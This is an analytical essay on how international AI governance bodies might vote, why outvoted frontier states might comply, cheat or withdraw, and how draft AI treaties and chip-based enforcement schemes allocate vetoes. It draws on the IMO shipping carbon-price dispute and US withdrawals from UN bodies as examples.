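Maggi and Morelli's model does not mention AI, so applying it here is an inference. The discount factor, d, also reflects the chance that the game will continue. Suppose a frontier state with a d of 0.95 believes there is a 20% chance each year that somebody's AI will settle the balance of power, making cooperation worthless to that state from then on. Its effective discount factor falls to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

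| What the outvoted state believes | Value of future cooperation | Does it comply at a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| The future matters somewhat (d = 0.9) | 9 | No |
| The future matters more (d = 0.95) | 19 | Yes |
| As in the second row, but AI has a 20% chance each year of ending the value of cooperation | 3.2 | No |
| As in the third row, but cooperation is worth 5 a year because it prevents disasters | 15.8 | Yes |

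Any annual chance above about 4% is enough to make this state defect, so its belief could be much weaker than 20%. The table also keeps the immediate cost at 10, but a government that thinks the next large training run could win the race would put the cost of forgoing that run much higher.

Fear of AI can also make a state more likely to comply, as the last row shows. A government that expects an unrestrained race to end badly for everyone, itself included, gains much more from each year of cooperation. Whether a state obeys therefore depends less on how powerful it expects AI to be than on whether it expects to win the race or suffer from it.

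Patell and Guest write that states usually hold each other to their promises through repeated dealings, which is possible only if the other states will have a chance to respond later. They add that a government's intentions can change with its power or personnel, so a promise that is sincere today may not reassure a rival. Finke thinks a reputation for keeping agreements is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, but considers this uncertain.

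The model's assumptions about states that drop out also fit AI poorly. In the basic model, the joint action fails if anyone drops out. In an extension, it can succeed with fewer participants, but those who drop out get no benefit. A state that secretly trained a large AI model, however, would still be safer because others had stopped, so even states that voted for a limit on training would be tempted to cheat. Maggi and Morelli deliberately set this problem aside.

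The model's punishment for defection would also be hard to apply in an AI body. The paper that introduced the model suggests that, instead of ending all cooperation, members could expel a defector, which would hurt the remaining members only a little. Expelling the United States or China from an AI body would hurt the others a great deal, because the body would no longer govern half of frontier AI development. A frontier state that knew this would doubt that the others would expel it.

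Finally, Maggi and Morelli model all members as equal. They expect that a powerful state would be harder to hold to a majority decision because it has less to lose if the organisation breaks up. The best rule might then give vetoes only to the powerful members. This is an intuition they have not proved, but such a rule would resemble the 1945 agreement to give five states vetoes in the UN Security Council.

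### Shipping and the vote that did not happen

A state that has lost a vote can comply, cheat or leave. A powerful state can also try to avoid losing, as the United States did at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping.

The IMO has 176 member states. In April 2025 its environment committee approved a Net-Zero Framework to cut greenhouse gases from ships. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), ships would have had to meet two tiers of targets for cleaner fuel between 2028 and 2035. Ships that missed them would have had to buy "remedial units", with the money going into a fund to help developing countries. The vote was 63 to 16, with 24 abstentions. The American delegation had walked out of the talks and did not vote.

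After approval, the framework still had to be adopted as an amendment to the main treaty on pollution from ships, which required a two-thirds majority of the treaty's parties present and voting. Its supporters in April had about 80% of the votes cast for or against, well above that threshold. Once adopted, the amendment would have bound every party that did not reject it in time, unless a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage, objected.

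On 12 August four American cabinet members issued the *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (2025). They called the framework a global carbon tax levied by an unaccountable UN organisation (US Department of Energy copy). They also put other members "on notice" that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" if its effort to defeat the framework failed (US Department of Commerce copy).

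On 10 October, a week before the planned adoption, three of the four became more specific. They were considering measures against countries that voted in favour, including blocking their ships from American ports, restricting visas, imposing commercial penalties and placing sanctions on officials, according to TerraDaily. E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* also reports threats of tariffs.

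On 17 October the members voted by 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. Most reports, including S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025), attribute the motion to Saudi Arabia. The lawyers Lamart, Nicholls and Campbell (2025) say instead that Singapore proposed the delay and Saudi Arabia asked for a vote on it. Some of the 57, including China, had voted for the framework in April (Argus Media, *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing*, 2025).

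The opponents needed only a simple majority to adjourn. But on those numbers, the framework would have failed anyway:

| Date | Question | In favour of going ahead | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Approve the framework | 63 | 16 | 80% |
| October 2025 | Adjourn for a year | 49 | 57 | 46% |
| Spring 2026 | Keep the framework as the basis for talks (stated positions, no vote) | 59 | 51 | 54% |

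Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84* reports a count for spring 2026 by researchers at University College London, who found that five countries had switched back to the framework and ten had moved from abstaining to supporting it, while only two had moved the other way. This suggests that many governments had wanted the framework but had backed away under pressure. The evidence is not conclusive, because supporting a basis for further talks was much less risky than voting for adoption under threat of American penalties, and some states may have had real doubts about the cost.

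The United States had asked the IMO in March to stop considering the framework. National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that a group of mostly oil-producing states, including Saudi Arabia and Russia, insisted on a decision by consensus. These states had themselves won a majority vote in October.

By September, observers thought at least two thirds of states supported central pricing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). That might have been enough for adoption, but the IMO held no vote. A working group in late November could not agree on a text, and some delegations argued that the pollution treaty did not allow mandatory payments. On 30 November the IMO decided to use the day reserved for the vote for ordinary committee business, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week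 as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

The committee ended its December session by approving a weaker outline as the likely basis for further talks. The outline starts with a single tier of targets and leaves the numbers open. It would also let companies invest in cleaner shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief adds that even this version may not win the majority it needs. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that talks resume in April and October 2027 and that no carbon price can take effect before 2029.

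When votes are public, even mild pressure of this kind can change a state's vote. Suppose the framework is worth 100 to a small island state whose vote has a one in fifty chance of deciding the result. Voting yes is then worth only 2 on average, so a penalty of 3 for voting yes is enough to change its vote. If every supporter reasons this way, the proposal fails even though all of them want it. A secret ballot would make punishment harder, but parliaments could not see how their own governments had voted, and the position of any state that had argued openly for a proposal would already be known.

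The United States could legally have refused the framework after losing the vote. That would not have helped American ships much, because countries in the pollution treaty must not treat ships from outside it more favourably in their ports. The United States therefore had a strong reason to stop the rule from passing. If defying or leaving an AI treaty would hurt a frontier state, that state would have a similar reason to put pressure on other members before a vote. It could threaten to withhold chips, cloud computing or military support from any member that voted for 10²⁴ FLOP. If the thirty-state body required two thirds of all its members, changing five votes would be enough to block the proposal.

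### The American withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the UN. They included the UN climate convention, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, UN Women, the UN Population Fund, the International Renewable Energy Agency and small technical groups such as the International Cotton Advisory Committee. Many of the UN bodies have no separate membership to give up, so for those the order meant that the United States would stop taking part in them or funding them.

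The White House said these bodies worked against American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, described them as redundant, wasteful, badly run or captured by others with hostile agendas. Neither gave a lost vote as a reason.

Lost votes are an unlikely explanation for the most prominent withdrawals, those of the United States from the climate convention and the climate panel. The convention has never adopted a voting rule and the panel approves its reports by consensus, so the United States could block decisions in both. It remained in the IMO, where a majority could outvote it. AP reported at the time that American officials wanted to concentrate on standard-setting bodies where the United States competes with China, and gave the IMO as an example.

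In Maggi and Morelli's model, a member never loses by staying in an organisation that decides by unanimity, because it can block any decision that would harm it. The American departures show that the model leaves out the cost of membership and the objections a government may have to what an organisation publishes or stands for. A veto would therefore not be enough to keep a frontier state in an AI body if its government saw no benefit in belonging.

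The American withdrawal from UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, is a better example of a lost vote leading to an exit. UNESCO's members admitted Palestine in 2011 by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. The United States voted against and stopped paying its dues, as American law required. It left at the end of 2018, returned in 2023, and in July 2025 announced that it would leave again at the end of 2026. The State Department cited the admission of Palestine, but also UNESCO's social and cultural causes. The United States reacted this way to a vote that did not require it to do anything, which is a little worrying for a body whose votes would restrict American companies.

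### What would make leaving costly

A state that gives notice of withdrawal from a treaty usually has to obey it for some time afterwards. Finke recommends a notice period of four months for an AI agreement, shorter than in most of the 86 agreements in a dataset he cites. He reasons that a country outside the agreement might start building a data centre big enough to catch up, and that members should be able to leave before it is finished. The fastest such project so far took about four months.

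If a new limit takes effect six months after the vote, as adjustments to the Montreal Protocol normally do, a state that can withdraw on four months' notice can lose the vote and leave before the limit applies to it. The notice period should therefore be at least as long as the delay before decisions take effect.

A notice period binds only states that respect it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it with one day left, and in 2003 claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. The climate convention requires a year's notice, which did not deter the United States. A long notice period gives other governments time to put pressure on a dependent state, but when a frontier state gives notice, the period mainly serves to warn its rival.

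Access to chips and shared models could persuade a state with no chip industry and no leading AI company to stay. If access were worth an extra 1 a year to such a state, the value of staying at d = 0.9 would double from 9 to 18, which is more than the cost of 10. This works only if members can take the access away. They can cut off a model that runs on their own computers, but not one whose weights they have already handed over.

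The same offer would do little for the United States, which would be supplying much of it. The United States relies on chip factories in Taiwan, but Taiwan needs American defence. Access might keep China in for some years, though, because it has wanted better foreign chips than American export controls allow. But the American government would have to allow sales of chips it has tried to withhold, and China would need them less as its own improved.

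Finke describes a much stronger form of control that some researchers have proposed, in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and each can halt development by withholding its key. This could in principle stop a frontier state without punishing it. But that state would have to let others install the system, and it might later replace the chips or the locks on its own territory.

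*Linked benefits.* A treaty can make access to trade, aid or research depend on membership. Members might, for example, refuse to buy AI services from companies in a state that had left. This could hurt American AI companies, which have many foreign customers, so they might lobby their government to stay. The threat would work only if members were willing to give up those services, which might include the best available.

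The shipping case suggests that a frontier state would do better than small states in such a contest. The United States could use access to its ports, visas and customers to put pressure on other members before they had adopted anything. Linking more benefits to an AI treaty would make small states more dependent on it, but would also give a frontier state more to threaten them with.

*Mutual monitoring.* In Maggi and Morelli's model, everyone sees a breach at once. If a state had an even chance of keeping a breach secret for good, it would expect to lose only half the value of cooperation. At d = 0.95 that is 9.5 instead of 19, which is less than the cost of 10, so the patient state would cheat. Reliable monitoring therefore matters as much as patience in keeping states to a decision.

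Monitoring is also one of the few benefits that a frontier state could not easily supply for itself. If the treaty let American and Chinese inspectors visit each other's data centres, either government would lose that access by leaving. But the prospect of losing inspections did not keep Russia participating in New START, under which Russia and the United States inspected each other's nuclear forces. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired three years later. Mutual monitoring is probably the most promising way to keep a frontier state in a treaty, but a serious enough quarrel can outweigh it.

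A smaller member has less to gain from monitoring, because it could do little by itself if it learned that the two powers were violating the limit.

*Scheduled review.* A limit can expire after a fixed period unless members vote to extend it. This reduces what an outvoted state loses by complying, rather than increasing what it loses by leaving. If an outvoted state would lose 10 under a permanent limit and 4 under a two-year limit, even the less patient state would accept the shorter one. The state also knows the date of the next vote, which it might win, and that may be enough to keep it from leaving.

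Finke notes two problems. Developers who expect a limit to lapse can use the remaining time to prepare for larger training runs, and everyone with an interest in the result knows when to lobby. The calculation also implies that a state that expects the agreement to lapse has more reason to cheat as the end of the term approaches, because it has less future cooperation to lose.

The states that lose from a limit may also find that the review goes against them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty provided that a majority of its parties would decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a formal vote, because a majority clearly supported this. Some non-nuclear states had wanted shorter extensions to keep pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm, and they lost that leverage. A frontier state would probably insist instead that the limit end unless it agreed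 to continue it. It might then accept a strict limit for two years, but after that it would have its veto back.

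## The voting rules in draft AI treaties

Researchers have drafted treaties and detailed plans for international AI bodies. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on AI development above an agreed amount of computation, but left the agency that would enforce it to later negotiations. More recent drafts specify who votes and what it takes to adopt a decision. They differ most on whether other countries should be able to outvote the United States and China.

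### Who would hold the votes

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is the draft most favourable to majority voting. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if built with anything like current methods. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and set up an agency to enforce the ban, overseen by a fifteen-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each hold a seat, and the treaty's parties would elect the other ten members for two-year terms. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto.

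The agency's Director-General proposes changes to the threshold. The Council seeks consensus for 24 hours and then decides by a majority of those present and voting. Eight votes are enough if all fifteen members vote, and six are enough if only the quorum of ten attends.

Two months after the book appeared, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, published a draft that keeps much of this wording but reverses the voting rule. The draft's Executive Council begins with only the United States and China. The two must reach consensus to adopt anything, and either can veto a decision of the technical body that runs the agreement. The Council may invite other parties to its discussions, but they cannot vote. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, still presents the draft as an agreement between the two countries that others join later.

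The two texts differ even more on amendments. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft requires unanimity, and a third of the parties must first support considering the amendment. If the Council recommends an amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. In the MIRI draft, an amendment takes effect "upon consensus of the Executive Council", so two countries could rewrite the treaty for everyone else.

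Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power by arguing that it "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities". They add that an agreement can adapt faster if fewer parties have to approve each change. They expect the two powers to bring in nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing economic sanctions if necessary.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* describes the project modelled on Intelsat, which would build AI as well as limit it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would follow ownership, with the United States owning 52% of the project and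 the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agree to stop training frontier models. Governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes.

A simple majority decides most matters, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States could block these decisions but would need allies to adopt them.

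Forethought gives the United States a majority mainly to make the plan politically feasible. The stricter rule for major decisions is meant to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence. Whether it would do so depends on how the treaty counts company shares. If companies bought the whole 23% and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, slightly more than two thirds. The only check on it would then be the agreement of the other founders.

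*Part III* of Aarne and Petrie's (2025) study of AI chips with built-in rules considers votes that the chips themselves would enforce. A security processor on each chip would accept new rules only as a software update carrying the right cryptographic signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. In the version they develop furthest, a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign the update. In the alternative, an update needs a set number of the total votes, such as 20 out of 30, and some states may hold more votes than others.

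### One proposal and three objectors

The two treaties start with a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, while Forethought's project would require approval only above 10²⁷. To compare the designs, suppose someone proposes a tenfold cut in each design's threshold, and every member state but one supports it. The objector is the United States in the first case, China in the second, and a state without frontier developers in the third. All three are members in every case. For the design that combines chips with a supermajority, assume that thirty states have one vote each and that a proposal needs twenty votes to pass.

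| Design | The United States objects | China objects | A state without frontier developers objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China council | Fails | Fails | Passes, as the objector has no vote |
| Fifteen-member council | Passes, 14 to 1 | Passes, 14 to 1 | Passes, 14 to 1 if the objector has a seat |
| Intelsat-style project | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Chips with named approvers | Fails | Fails | Passes, unless the objector is in a bloc that refuses to sign |
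| Chips with a supermajority | Passes, 29 to 1 | Passes, 29 to 1 | Passes, 29 to 1 |

The result for Forethought's project assumes that a simple majority sets the threshold, since the plan does not list setting the threshold as a major decision. Even if it were a major decision, the United States could still block the cut and China still could not, because China would need more than a third of the votes and could buy no more than 23%.

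A state without frontier developers loses under nearly every design, so the choice of design matters mostly to the United States and China. China does worse than the United States only in Forethought's project, which excludes China from the founders on the assumption that the United States would not accept it. If China stayed out, it would lose access to AI trade with the members unless it stopped training frontier models.

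A frontier state would rarely object alone. On the fifteen-member council, the United States could defeat a cut if seven other members voted with it. Britain and France have permanent seats and might side with it, and the fate of the shipping levy suggests that the United States could effectively pressure several elected members.

The US–China council also leaves more room for tightening than the table suggests. Each country's inspectors can block individual training runs above 10²² FLOP anywhere, so these runs need both countries' approval. If China vetoed a cut in the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, American inspectors could still impose the stricter limit in practice by refusing to approve runs between those figures. China could do the same to the United States. This power is crude, because either country could retaliate by refusing every run in the other's laboratories.

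The treaty with the fifteen-member council has the opposite default. A developer may go ahead with a proposed run if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period as often as it likes.

### Technical officials under a political veto

Both treaties give much of the detailed work to technical officials, who would monitor training runs and propose new thresholds. The officials could also order a pause if a model showed worrying capabilities during training. Scher and colleagues argue that a technical body can act quickly and that the veto still protects each Council member.

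Under the MIRI draft, a single Council member can block a new threshold, whereas a government that opposes one under the EU's AI Act needs a majority to block it. The draft would apparently let the United States veto an order to pause an American company's training run, although Chinese inspectors could then refuse to approve the company's next run.

A state can also weaken the officials by blocking appointments, as the United States did with the WTO's appeals court. The MIRI draft requires consensus to appoint the Director-General. The term is four years, renewable once, so the two powers would have to agree on a new person at least every eight years. If either refused, nobody would have clear authority to propose a tighter threshold or order an emergency cut. The appointment needs a two-thirds majority of the fifteen-member council, so six members could block it.

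The consensus rule gives a serving Director-General some independence. Recall also requires both countries to agree, so neither could remove a Director-General on its own merely for proposing a limit it disliked.

### Collusion and paralysis

Aarne and Petrie explain that major states would probably refuse a plain supermajority because a group with enough votes could write rules that slowed a type of chip or model used mainly by one country, perhaps to force it to share its technology. Under a rule requiring k of n votes, a state is safe from this only if it holds more than n − k votes. If 20 of 30 votes are required, it needs 11, since holding 10 would leave the others the 20 they need. (Aarne and Petrie give the figure as n − k, which is one vote too few.) They expect major states to demand enough votes to block any update, which would make the supermajority similar to a system of named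 approvers.

One argument for letting a supermajority overrule a single state is that it could stop that state from gaining too much power. States might agree to this if they did not know which of them would be the target, but the United States and China know that they are the likely targets.

This is also the strongest objection to the fifteen-member council, where eight members with no frontier companies could set a threshold that affected only one or two countries. The permanent seats would let the United States and China take part in every discussion but would not keep them from being outvoted.

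Requiring every approver's signature prevents this kind of collusion but makes paralysis more likely. Aarne and Petrie point out that the approver most willing to take risks then decides how much risk everyone runs, because new restrictions must wait until that government is worried too. Adding approvers makes paralysis even more likely. If each has a 0.95 chance of supporting a proposal, as assumed earlier, five approvers would all agree only 77% of the time, compared with about 90% for two. Governments outside the group will want to join, so Scher and colleagues leave membership of their Council open to negotiation, but each new member would bring another veto.

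The MIRI draft would also let its two voting members, the United States and China, collude against everyone else. They could approve exemptions that mainly suited their own companies, or amend the treaty to keep other countries from catching up. A state such as India or France would be consenting to whatever the two later agreed, and the sovereignty objection is strongest against open-ended mandates of this kind. The draft's defense of this arrangement is partly practical, since no agreement would work without the two powers, but other governments could accept that both need a veto and still ask for a vote of their own.

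Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of smaller states could act as a single approver, so that the major powers could not change the rules without the bloc's signature. The bloc would still need its own voting rule, and a member outvoted within it would have no further protection.

A different weakness of Forethought's plan is that the United States could outvote all the other founders on most matters, even though they would pay for the project and agree to stop frontier training outside it. Their main safeguards are physical. Data centres would be spread across the founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting the weights would require two thirds of the founders.

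Four founders could therefore keep a finished model locked. If each government could use the switches alone, New Zealand could stop the project despite holding a tiny share of the votes. The switches would protect the smaller founders if the United States tried to take over the project, but they would also let one government threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated concession. Most countries would have no such safeguard. Forethought concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks that a broader one may not be feasible.

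### Limits that move more easily in one direction

Treaties usually require the same number of votes to tighten a limit as to relax it. Under an asymmetric rule, a fifteen-member council might need eight votes to lower a training threshold but twelve to raise it. This would protect the limit from commercial lobbying and from governments that grow complacent, since any four members could block an increase.

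This rule would also make mistakes hard to correct. Suppose eight members lower the threshold after a frightening accident, and investigators later find that the amount of training had nothing to do with it. Even if eleven members then wanted to restore the old threshold, the other four could block them. A frontier state would resist this rule more than it would resist ordinary majority voting, because each defeat could become permanent. A country that hoped to develop its own models later might do the same.

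The treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a partial version of this rule. The Council can change the threshold by a simple majority, but needs a two-thirds majority to exempt a particular activity, such as training for medicine or self-driving cars. If all fifteen members vote, it would take ten votes to let one medical project exceed the threshold but only eight to raise it for everybody, which the drafters probably did not intend.

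Finke notes that raising a compute limit far enough has the same effect as ending the agreement. Eight Council members could therefore end a ban in practice, even though formally amending it requires every party's consent. Opponents could argue that such a large increase was a "fundamental revision" and needed an amendment, but the revision clause does not specify who would decide.

Under the MIRI draft, either power can veto any change to the threshold, whether it would relax or tighten the limits. Scher and colleagues count this need for consensus as a strength because it makes the agreement resistant to short-term pressure to relax the limits, but it also makes the agreement equally resistant to pressure to tighten them.

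A fixed threshold also becomes looser over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. After about two years at that rate, a model that would originally have taken 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take 10²⁴. A veto that blocked a tenfold cut in the threshold for two years would permit about as much extra capability as a vote to raise the threshold tenfold at the start. The draft tries to slow this by banning research into more efficient training methods, and its case for a rule that is hard to change depends heavily on that ban working.

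The reverse asymmetry makes limits hard to tighten and easy to relax. Aarne and Petrie describe a ratchet under which the rules on a chip can only become more permissive. A simple way to build one is to let owners refuse updates, since they would install only those that gave them more freedom. A state buying such chips would know from the start the strictest rules it could face, and no later majority could add a restriction aimed at it, which would answer much of the sovereignty objection.

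But a ratchet would prevent members from acting on new evidence of danger, and owners could refuse updates that repaired security flaws. A ratchet would make most sense if the first rules were very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine governments agreeing, after a major incident, to ban all large computing jobs and then add exceptions for those that prove safe. States that feared AI would prefer this plan to a lenient starting rule, while a state close to a valuable breakthrough would object to the initial ban.

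### Limits that lapse

A temporary limit forces members to decide again, and its effect depends on what happens if they cannot agree.

| Temporary measure | If members do not agree in time | Who has to find the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cut in a training threshold | The old, higher threshold returns | States that want the stricter limit |
| Agreement for a fixed term | The limit ends | States that want to keep a limit |
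| Rules on AI chips that need regular updates | The chips lock or fall back to basic rules | States that want to keep using the chips |

Both treaties let the Director-General lower the threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the cut expires after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Suppose officials learn of a method that makes models trained with 10²³ FLOP dangerous, and the Director-General lowers the threshold to 10²². On the fifteen-member council, supporters have 30 days to win a majority. On the US–China council, either power can let the cut expire by withholding its approval, and it might be able to cancel the cut sooner by using its general veto over the technical body.

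Thirty days would give governments time to examine the evidence before companies started new training runs. Neither treaty specifies whether the Director-General may renew the order when it lapses. If renewal is allowed, the Director-General could keep an emergency limit in force month after month without the Council's approval, and a frontier state would want the text to rule that out.

Finke recommends a longer version for the agreement as a whole. States would accept a limit for a fixed period and set up a new organisation at the start. When the period ended, the organisation would specify the conditions under which AI development could safely continue. This lets governments sign before they agree on what counts as safe, but it postpones the hardest vote. A state that expected to dislike the organisation's conditions would want a veto over them before signing.

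For AI chips that enforce their own rules, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each set of rules might last three months, so that nobody could keep using an outdated version. If every approver had to sign each renewal, any one of them could threaten to let the rules expire and shut down the world's AI chips unless it got what it wanted. The threat would be most serious from a state that had secretly learned to break the lock on its own chips, because only its rivals' chips would stop working.

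Their solution is to require every signature for new rules but only a majority to extend the existing ones. An approver that objected to a lower threshold could then keep the old one, but could not turn off everyone's chips by refusing an extension. With only three approvers, however, any two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

Requiring very few signatures for an extension creates a different risk. All the approvers might publicly adopt a stricter rule while one secretly extends the old rule for some of its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie propose that chips report which version they are running, and that the devices holding the approvers' keys be designed not to sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details of the second safeguard to further research.

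Both sides would benefit if a chip could fall back to a basic set of rules instead of locking completely. These rules would allow small computations and perhaps the ordinary use of existing models, so an outvoted state could refuse a new update and still run its hospitals' software. Aarne and Petrie think this would make supermajority voting easier to accept, but they doubt that a major state would tolerate being shut out of frontier research indefinitely. They also expect the fallback to be very hard to build into early versions of the chips.

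### Leaving the agreement or breaking the lock

Both treaties let a state leave on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it must give up or disable its equipment for making advanced chips and every cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. After leaving, it would still face sabotage or military attack if other states had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence.

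These terms would almost rule out leaving for a country that depended on AI, including one that had never had a vote on the US–China council. They are a less credible deterrent to the United States or China, because enforcing them would mean forcing a nuclear power to dismantle its data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

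Chips with expiring rules would enforce the exit terms by themselves, because a state that left would stop receiving updates. It would then have to break the lock. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a state would try. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of losing an AI race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Cheating does not pay if

v × (1 − c) × w < 1,

where v is the value of winning the race, c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and w is the cheater's chance of winning if it does not. If v is 1.5 and c is 10%, a state should cheat only if w is above about 74%. If v is 2, the figure falls to about 56%.

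One concern is that building a treaty's rules into chips could give a state more to gain from cheating. When inspectors catch a cheat under an ordinary treaty, its rivals can start racing at once, but a state that broke the lock on its chips would be competing against rivals whose chips still obeyed the rules. A single software flaw might free a huge number of chips from the rules overnight. Fear of this could keep a state from joining, even if it had a veto over every update.

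Repeated defeats in votes might make a frontier state more willing to cheat, although the model does not include voting. If losing votes reduced the value of cooperation to the state from 1 to 0.8, and v and c stayed at 1.5 and 10%, it would cheat at any w above about 59% instead of 74%. Aarne and Petrie note that a country behind in AI could offer the leader concessions to make an equal agreement worth joining. A majority that wanted the power to outvote the leader would probably have to offer more.
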